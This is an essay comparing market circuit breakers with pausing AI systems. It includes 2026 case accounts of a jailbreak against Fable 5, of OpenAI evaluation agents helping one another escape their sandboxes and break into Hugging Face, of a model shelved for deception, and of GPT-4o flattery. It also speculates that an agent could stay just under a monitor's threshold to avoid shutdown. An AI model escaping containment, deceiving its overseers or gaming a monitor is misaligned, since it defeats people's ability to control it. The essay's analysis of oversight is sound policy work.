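On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American markets opened with far more sellers than buyers. SEC staff counted 1,278 single-stock pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares, were particularly badly affected.

Such a fund normally trades close to the value of its basket, because traders buy it whenever it is cheaper than the shares inside. But trading in many of those shares had paused or hadn't opened yet. Traders couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, so they held back from buying, and some funds fell more than 30% even though their holdings had fallen much less.

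The pauses then slowed the recovery. If a fund reopened at a very low price, exchanges set its new price band around that price. Trading paused again when buyers, pushing the price back towards the fund's proper value, reached the top of the band. Other exchanges could also resume trading a stock after ten minutes if its main exchange hadn't reopened it, which left traders without a common reopening price.

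Rule changes approved in 2017 dealt with both problems. All exchanges now wait for the main one to hold a reopening auction, which collects orders and finds a single price for them. If the orders are too one-sided, the main exchange extends the pause five minutes at a time and widens the range of prices it will accept. The pause now has a restart condition, whereas previously a timer could end it.

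### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% soon after 1 p.m. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about six minutes.

On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed after the pause, the loss reached 7% in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days.

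Investors returning from the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next morning. Anyone who might need to sell that day had a strong reason to do so immediately. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and failed to stabilise the market.

The first two US thresholds, 7% and 13%, are six percentage points apart, and reaching the second causes only another 15-minute halt. The US circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The Westlaw Journal notes that all four were 15-minute halts after falls of 7%. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6% on 9 March, 9.5% on 12 March, 12.0% on 16 March and 5.2% on 18 March. Prices often kept falling after the halt, but the decline never reached the 13% threshold.

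### The magnet effect

A halt threshold tends to draw prices towards it because traders rush to act before trading stops. Researchers call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that it can happen even when everyone is calm and rational, though people often attribute it to panic.

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about a share's prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. Borrowing is fairly safe while the market is open, because an optimist can sell a few shares each time the price drops. A halt that lasts for the rest of the day prevents those sales.

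Suppose an optimist has $100 of savings, borrows another $100 and puts it all into shares. If the shares lose half their value during the halt, the savings are gone. So the optimist would rather sell enough shares to repay the loan before trading stops. But the only buyers are pessimists, who won't buy more shares unless the price falls.

Both groups can foresee that lower price, so they will pay less even before the halt. As the price approaches the threshold, small pieces of bad news cause larger falls, because each one also makes a halt more likely. The breaker therefore makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions.

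Being unable to sell for five minutes is much less dangerous than being unable to sell until tomorrow, so a short pause should give traders less reason to rush to sell before it starts. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2001) gives this some support. It reports a laboratory experiment with nine small markets under three rules: after a large price move, trading continued, paused, or closed for the rest of the session. Participants traded earlier when they faced a closure. This did no measurable harm, since the breakers had no effect on trading profits or on how far prices strayed from the asset's true value, but nine markets are too few to rule out small effects.

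### Evidence from real markets

After the March 2020 halts, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy suggested that sellers might either rush to trade before a closure or hold back orders that could trigger one. The World Federation of Exchanges studied detailed trade and price data from those halts and found that traders tended to hold back. On average, share returns stabilised after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The federation represents exchanges, which run circuit breakers, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

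Its study also found, according to Investment Executive, that the gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell widened after the halts. A wider gap makes trading more expensive. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* likewise found wider gaps and greater volatility just after reopening. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the paper concludes that the halts helped overall. It also found that exchanges reopened at noticeably different times.

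Four halts in ten days, all from one crisis, are a small sample. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found no magnet effect. If thresholds attracted prices, trading should have become faster and more aggressive just before each interruption, but it gradually slowed.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found the opposite. It examined stocks that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse, when a market-wide breaker was close to triggering. By one measure, the ceilings' pull on prices became six times as strong when the index was 3% away from the breaker's threshold. The sample was small, so the size of that increase is very uncertain.

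Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe the evidence as mixed, and market-wide halts are too rare to settle it. The length of the halt could explain some of the disagreement. The interruptions in Clapham's study were brief and the American halts lasted 15 minutes, while China's second threshold closed the market for the day. If so, a drawback of more disruptive stops is that they give people more reason to rush to act before the stop takes effect. China's breaker also differed in other ways, particularly in how close together its thresholds were, so length alone may not have caused its failure.

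Designers could also change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a mathematical model that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a particular price.

### South Korea's frequent pauses

A brief trading pause has recently become routine in South Korea's stock market. The "sidecar" suspends automated program trading for five minutes after the price of index futures moves sharply, usually by at least 5% for the main market. Other investors can keep trading. The country's two main markets had triggered it 72 times in 2026 by 30 July, according to Lee's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026), and 81 times by 23 September, according to figures in Im's *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (2026).

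The sidecar often failed to prevent a market-wide halt. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the five-minute pause until a circuit breaker halted the whole market. On 6 November, three minutes after trading opened, another fall of more than 8% stopped all trading in the main market for 20 minutes. That was the tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

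Critics told Lee that orders build up during a sidecar and surge when it ends, and that investors may rush to trade before it starts. They also doubt that five minutes can change the market's direction. But the economist Shin Se-don argued that prices had risen too far and some fall was inevitable. If so, the pause wasn't meant to prevent that fall, and the number of activations is weak evidence of whether it worked.

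*Critical Market Crashes* also notes that in 1987, France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers and some of the largest losses. This suggests that a halt can't do much to stop a fall if investors still want to sell after they have had time to think. It doesn't show that the breakers caused the losses, since countries with unstable markets may be more likely to adopt them.

Korean traders can't switch off the sidecar even if they tire of it, but regulators can. The United States scrapped its version in 1999 after the SEC found that halts could interfere with finding the right price. Hong Kong uses a milder measure that keeps a stock trading within a fixed price range for five minutes.

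### How far the comparison with AI holds

A market halt has an unusually clear trigger. Everyone can see whether an index has fallen 7%, and the fall is itself part of the harm. An alert about an AI agent is usually only evidence of a hidden problem, and people may disagree about what it means.

Some AI deployments do have comparable measures. An operator can track how much money an agent has spent, how many files it has deleted or how many passwords it has requested in an hour. Limits on these would work much like a broker's risk checks, and could stop an agent that failed the way Knight's server did. But operators can't tell from these counts whether a model is deceiving them or could help someone make a weapon.

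American stock exchanges also share a clock and stop together in a market-wide halt. AI companies have no shared signal to stop. If one company's agents stop halfway through a job, another company's agents may keep acting on the unfinished work. The 2010 crash is a warning, because many pauses that were sensible individually combined to make the market worse. Exchanges can also undo more of the damage than AI companies can, and they cancelled thousands of trades after that crash.

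Exchanges also have much more practice at reopening than AI developers do. They open each trading day with an auction and use much the same method after a halt, so their staff and systems practise it about 250 times a year. AI developers could get similar practice by releasing new versions to a small share of users before expanding access, and restoring paused models in the same way. They would still need to practise restoring several systems at once, since the trouble in August 2015 came from hundreds of securities reopening while traders needed the prices of some to price the others.

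The SEC's rules bind every US stock exchange, so no exchange loses business to a rival by obeying a market-wide halt. An AI developer that pauses on its own can lose customers within minutes, and it can often change the threshold that triggers the pause. A common regulator would reduce both problems, though regulators also abandon stops that seem to be making things worse, as China's did when it suspended its circuit breaker.

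A pause during which nobody investigates is also likely to do much more good in a market than in an AI system. The five-second pause in 2010 could help before anyone understood the crash, because it gave buyers time to return. A faulty AI model will still be faulty after a pause of any length unless somebody repairs it.

Customers and developers could anticipate an AI threshold much as traders do. If customers knew that another serious alert would take a model offline for a month, they might rush to finish their work, including work that needed more checking. A developer that expected a ban on large training runs might start one early. A longer stop would give both groups a stronger reason to hurry.

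An AI agent could also respond to a threshold if it knew about it and had a reason to avoid being stopped. If it expected to be cut off soon, it might take its most important action first. If it knew that five suspicious actions would end its session, it might stop at four. A single trader can't prop up the whole S&P 500, but an agent controls its own actions and a developer usually runs its own tests. Both may therefore stay just below a threshold, or appear to, and developers have an incentive not to declare that they have crossed one.

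Some European exchanges keep their exact limits secret, which makes them harder to anticipate. AI operators could also keep their detectors' limits secret and vary them from one session to the next. Secrecy is less suitable for the capability thresholds in a developer's public promises, because outsiders need to know those thresholds to check whether the developer has kept its promises.

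## AI systems that were stopped, and how they came back

AI companies don't publish how often they stop their systems, whereas anyone can look up how often American exchanges paused individual stocks in 2025. The known stops of major AI systems are few enough to go through one at a time, and most became public because customers lost a service or someone outside the company was harmed.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

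Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one within days and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call about something else.

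The evidence was a report in which Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. White House officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the report, and the agency replied that it believed people could remove the model's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The head of export controls later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

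Anthropic tested the report's findings on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

This is good evidence that the report revealed nothing dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Amazon's researchers may have stopped well short of what the technique could unlock. Officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. More testing could have settled the more important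 one, which was whether the jailbreak could unlock those abilities.

A short pause suits that kind of doubt, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Officials called the order that followed a "last resort", according to Politico reporting cited by IAPP. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

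A few days of joint testing might have satisfied both sides. But nobody had agreed in advance who would run the tests or what result would let the model return, and 90 minutes is very little time to work that out.

Lutnick's order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The US "deemed export" standard treats giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate these people from its other users, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If Anthropic had already verified the nationality of even its largest customers' staff, it could have kept serving part of the market.

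The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, and Herrera and Nolan report that both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Nobody has published a total cost. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded after the launch (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). A British MP said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. Other European politicians argued that their countries should stop depending on technology that a foreign government could switch off. Restoring the model won't have removed that worry.

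The order may also make companies hesitate to report the next jailbreak they find. Amazon reported a flaw in a product from its partner Anthropic, and three days after launch Anthropic had lost the product. Nolan quotes a policy researcher, Ben Murphy, who warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. A stop of only a few hours would have given Amazon, and any company in its position, much less reason to keep quiet.

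Accounts differed on what had to happen before the model could restart. Sacks said Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could do little about. In other press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. After four days the talks were at an impasse.

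Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and more joint research. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Limiting the first release to known organisations gave officials a smaller risk to accept. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

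The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably safe, so that a jailbreak would have to get further past them to reach anything harmful. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users are told and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a false trigger gives them a somewhat worse answer. These small stops are much less disruptive than withdrawing the model. But if the reported technique was as minor as Anthropic says, programmers are putting up with the extra interruptions for very little safety.

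Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would give each jailbreak four scores: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale would have shown much sooner that the two sides in the June dispute disagreed mainly about the first two scores, though it wouldn't have ended the dispute.

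### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI stopped its hacking evaluations twice in July 2026, and the first stop ended too soon. It began on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an internal server to fail. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, according to OpenAI, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

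The two-day stop had the features of a good pause. It was quick and easy to lift, and the engineers fixed what they had found. But the leaders of the response hadn't understood that agents working on separate tasks were helping one another escape, so they fixed the server and restarted the same agents. Another team had seen signs of this behaviour in late May. A longer stop would have helped only if somebody had put those observations together.

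The second stop began with an alert on 19 July about unusual activity involving the rebuilt server's accounts. Hugging Face had announced its break-in three days earlier, and OpenAI, a customer, had asked it on 17 July whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so OpenAI had clearer evidence that the alarm was real than most operators will get.

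OpenAI widened the shutdown over the next ten days. On 19 and 20 July it stopped the evaluation, blocked anyone from running it again and at first cut off all outbound network access from its research containers. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models responsible and locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had still been receiving a little traffic. The company is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task, which should make a copy harder to overlook.

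OpenAI also paused work well beyond the models involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a halt to frontier inference in the company's research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them itself. Its largest planned run remained on hold in August. Customers kept access to its products throughout. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) calls it the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

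The company spoke of "great cost" without giving a figure. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and the delay to research. At the two dollars per chip-hour used earlier, leaving 10,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost another $6.7 million. A frontier laboratory has many more chips than that, though it can use most of them for other work.

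OpenAI restarted its research one workload at a time. It soon restored a restricted way for models to run code, then checked whether each type of work could safely resume. Some could restart under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments before the rest.

Reopening projects in sequence, rather than all together, keeps a problem in one from holding up the others. It also gives staff a chance to notice trouble while little is running. But it is slow, and engineers whose projects reopen last may experience the pause as a shutdown. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still paused for Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework.

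### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on the evaluations in July. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers every use of Astra with tools.

Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces (roughly a word or part of a word). Anything suspicious goes to more capable AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in context. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, safety, security and research staff then have another 30 minutes to either show that it is a false alarm or pause the activity.

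The wait could therefore last an hour in total. In July, agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several of the company's computer clusters, so a pause after an hour could have prevented most of the damage. The same pause might come far too late to stop an agent that only needs to copy one file. OpenAI is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

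OpenAI says the new system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. I would treat this claim carefully, because a monitor will naturally look good on a case its designers have just studied. OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and says it used that hindsight to make its monitor better at catching this type of behaviour in its review.

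Paging staff also doesn't stop a system by itself. Staff correctly traced the 27 June alert to its cause but let the evaluation continue, and they might have done the same after an earlier alert.

The more important change is that, under the new rule, responders who are unsure need a reason to let an evaluation continue. In June the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Responders could not have shown that the 27 June alarm was false, because it was true. The rule alone would therefore have called for a pause, even with the old detector, if the company had classed that alert as serious enough.

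The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it watches, though this varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI pays for it whether or not an alarm ever sounds, and the earlier calculations left this cost out. The illustrative operator's protection was worth $80 million a year to the public, or $76 million after paying for false triggers. Monitoring at 20% would cancel out that $76 million once the monitored inference cost $380 million a year. The operator, which bore only 4% of the harm, was already losing money on the arrangement and would have even more reason to cut back.

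### What happened to the held run

A research model escaped again in September. It used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had spent part of the summer strengthening its environments against such escapes, but they still weren't secure after the first pause. The September escape appears to have been much less serious than the earlier one.

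This time OpenAI built offline training environments, then had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company said on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with internet access barred during frontier training.

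It remains unclear whether this included the largest run, which had been on hold since at least 18 August. OpenAI may have started it or merged it into later plans. A company can drop a run that never began in this way without announcing a cancellation.

OpenAI followed a similar pattern with a model it used internally, according to IT Brief UK. It gave limited access, paused when problems emerged, used the failures to improve its tests and safeguards, and restored limited access. The new controls were deliberately cautious at first, and the company has since adjusted them to interrupt people less. The adjustment could be sensible tuning or the start of the drift towards switching a safeguard off. Outsiders would need to know how many real problems the looser controls miss to tell which it is.

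### Shelving a model before release

In September 2026 OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

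Customers lost nothing they had been using, because OpenAI's earlier models stayed available. The company gave up some weeks of revenue from a better product, then released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Acting on doubts about a model is probably least disruptive before release. But stopping a release does nothing about the risks of using the model inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

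### Waymo and Cruise

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. After the ban, it paused freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

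The narrow stop kept most of the business running, and passengers could often take a slower route through the city. It may also have been safer than stopping everything, because a fallback can be worse than the faulty system it replaces. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, a complete halt would have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars.

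On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but here it added to her injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise halted driverless rides in every other city within two days. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise would have had to satisfy the department to get its permits back.

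Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Its cars returned to some cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money the service would still need.

Cruise's suspension in California became permanent because its owner stopped funding the company before it regained its permits. The state never ordered Cruise to close. Regulators were concerned about more than the crash, because they had to trust Cruise's account of any repair. Hiding part of an incident may shorten an operator's initial dispute with regulators but make its suspension much longer.

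### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people's anger. OpenAI had released the update after its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Complaints over the following weekend revealed the problem that the tests had missed. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and the next day began returning all users to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Users lost almost nothing, because they had been using that version only days before. The company abandoned the update and said it would treat similar problems as a reason to block future releases.

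OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The removal wasn't a safety measure. Many people had built their work around the older model or become attached to it, and they protested loudly. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

Because OpenAI had kept the weights, it could almost immediately reverse its unpopular decision to withdraw the model. Supporters of stops that are hard to undo could reasonably find this worrying, because the same users might have protested just as loudly if OpenAI had withdrawn the model for harming people. Many users enjoy flattery, and OpenAI thought that training on their thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the model's flattery in April. If users' approval can help cause a fault, public pressure is a poor guide to when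 a model should return.

### Comparing the nine stops

| Stop | Trigger and evidence | Scope | Time to stop | Main cost | Restart condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak report and government order | Both models, all users | Under five hours from the order | Lost service and trust abroad | Unclear at first, then a new classifier and wider cooperation | Fable 5 back after 19 days, with more false positives |
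| OpenAI evaluations, early July 2026 | Server failure and signs of a takeover | One server and the hacking evaluations | About a day | Two days of testing | Known weaknesses fixed | Agents escaped again by the next day |
| OpenAI research, from 19 July 2026 | Security alert, then matching credentials | Responsible models, then much frontier research | A day for the evaluation, ten for the last copy | Investigation and delayed research | New controls for each workload | Gradual restart |
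| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Model reached the internet | Most capable models | Not disclosed | Delayed training | Offline environments and attack tests | Resumed by 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor alignment tests | One unreleased model | Before release | Delayed revenue | None announced | Later model released in November |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered a closure | Freeway rides | Not disclosed | Slower or lost trips | California's consent in that state | City rides continued |
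| Cruise, October 2023 | Injury and disputed disclosures | All driverless rides | 22 days after the crash | Jobs and, eventually, the business | Regulator's approval | Closed before driverless rides returned |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' complaints | One version | Three days after release, plus a day to finish | Very little | None, as OpenAI dropped the update | Earlier version restored |
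| GPT-4o retirement, August 2025 | Launch of a replacement | One model in ChatGPT | Same day | Disrupted work and attachments | None planned | Restored to paying users within days |

Once somebody decided to stop a system, stopping it usually took a day or less. The longer delays came before the decision, while people argued about the evidence or missed what it meant, and after the system stopped, while they tried to agree that it could return. A faster way to stop the systems would have made little difference in most of these cases.

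Nine cases are too few to show how common any outcome is. They are also a poor guide to pauses that cause little disruption, because the stops that become public tend to be large, disputed or badly handled. If an engineer at a laboratory freezes a run for half an hour, finds a harmless bug and carries on, nobody outside the laboratory will hear about it. This list therefore makes stopping look more disruptive than it usually is.

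These outcomes also don't show that long stops cause failure. Cruise was stopped for longer than Fable 5 partly because somebody had been badly injured and regulators no longer trusted the company. Its owner's finances mattered too. Nobody can test whether a shorter suspension in 2023 would have led to a different outcome.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and their admissions are more convincing than their reassurances. OpenAI had little to gain by disclosing that staff let the June run continue, or that it restarted evaluations a day before the agents escaped again, but it had a strong interest in saying that its new monitor would have raised the alarm in time. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently examined how the agents behaved, but their work doesn't show how well the new rule works when a tired engineer is paged at night.

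The most useful figures OpenAI has yet to publish are fairly simple: how many serious alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause, how long the pauses last and how many pauses turn out to be justified. Exchanges already publish most of this for trading halts. The 30-minute rule is promising, but outsiders can't check how well it works until AI companies publish these figures too.

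## Laboratories' promises to pause

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026, after its agents had broken into another company. A pause commitment is supposed to take effect before such an incident. A developer gives up almost nothing by making the promise years ahead, but keeping it could cost billions, because by then the developer has customers, investors and rivals a few months behind. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, never having had to pause under it.

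### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that reached a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, needed the safeguards of the matching level. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

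The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Since the leading developers are a few months apart, this could happen in an ordinary year. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions on these grounds, it would press the US government to regulate.

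METR, which evaluates AI models, recommended an exception when it helped develop the idea in 2023. It wanted any developer that used the exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR and later led Anthropic's rewrite, now thinks such a warning would alarm people less than expected. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he expects that in the current climate a developer could invoke the exception and nobody would do anything.

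The policy did produce safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It had to build classifiers to block dangerous answers, keep their running costs low, handle complaints about false positives and get partner companies to use the classifiers too. Karnofsky doubts that so many busy departments would have cooperated without a published goal. Anthropic didn't need to pause, because it had the protections ready.

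The company also changed its rules when they became awkward. The version it adopted that same month excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered employees with authorised access to the weights, and that guarding against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that it had earlier finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Both changes were reasonable, but they show how easily a company can change its own rules.

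### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards into the second category and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic confirmed in April that it may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this division, and in it the company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

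Anthropic's first reason was competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This is a stronger claim than saying that pausing is burdensome. It mainly concerns s in the trigger rule, p > C/(sL), where s is the share of the loss that a stop prevents. If a lone pause hands the lead to a more reckless developer, s is negative, and even strong evidence of danger would not justify the pause.

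That depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would take its place. It may well be, but few companies think otherwise of themselves.

Karnofsky also doubts that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would like everyone to stop but nobody dares to stop alone. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also doesn't expect a pause to work as a warning. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its competitors to recruit and raise money. He accepts that a lone pause might be right one day, and has private notes on when, but he has very little confidence that he could specify the conditions in advance.

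The second reason is that a highly disruptive consequence affects the people measuring the danger. The next safeguards in the old policy would have had to protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. RAND had judged that its top standard of security was "currently not possible". So if Anthropic's evaluators had declared a threshold crossed, they would in effect have been ordering a long shutdown.

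Karnofsky describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Like an engineer, a company that expects trouble for a needless pause will want more evidence before pausing.

One decision from that period left room for such pressure to matter. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. To its credit, it published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Nothing suggests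 that the determination was wrong, but outsiders had to trust the subjective judgment of a company that stood to lose if the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had no clear measurement of the biological risk from its models. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared before the work was finished. More than nine months after switching on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that they were necessary.

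Karnofsky once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for developers to prevent harm, but late enough for governments to be convinced. He now prefers ambitious but achievable goals. In his comparison, a runner who aims for a personal record over five kilometres will finish sooner than one who aims for the world record. This is good advice for getting work done, but it doesn't help much if only the harder goal would make the model safe.

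### The critics and GovAI's verdict

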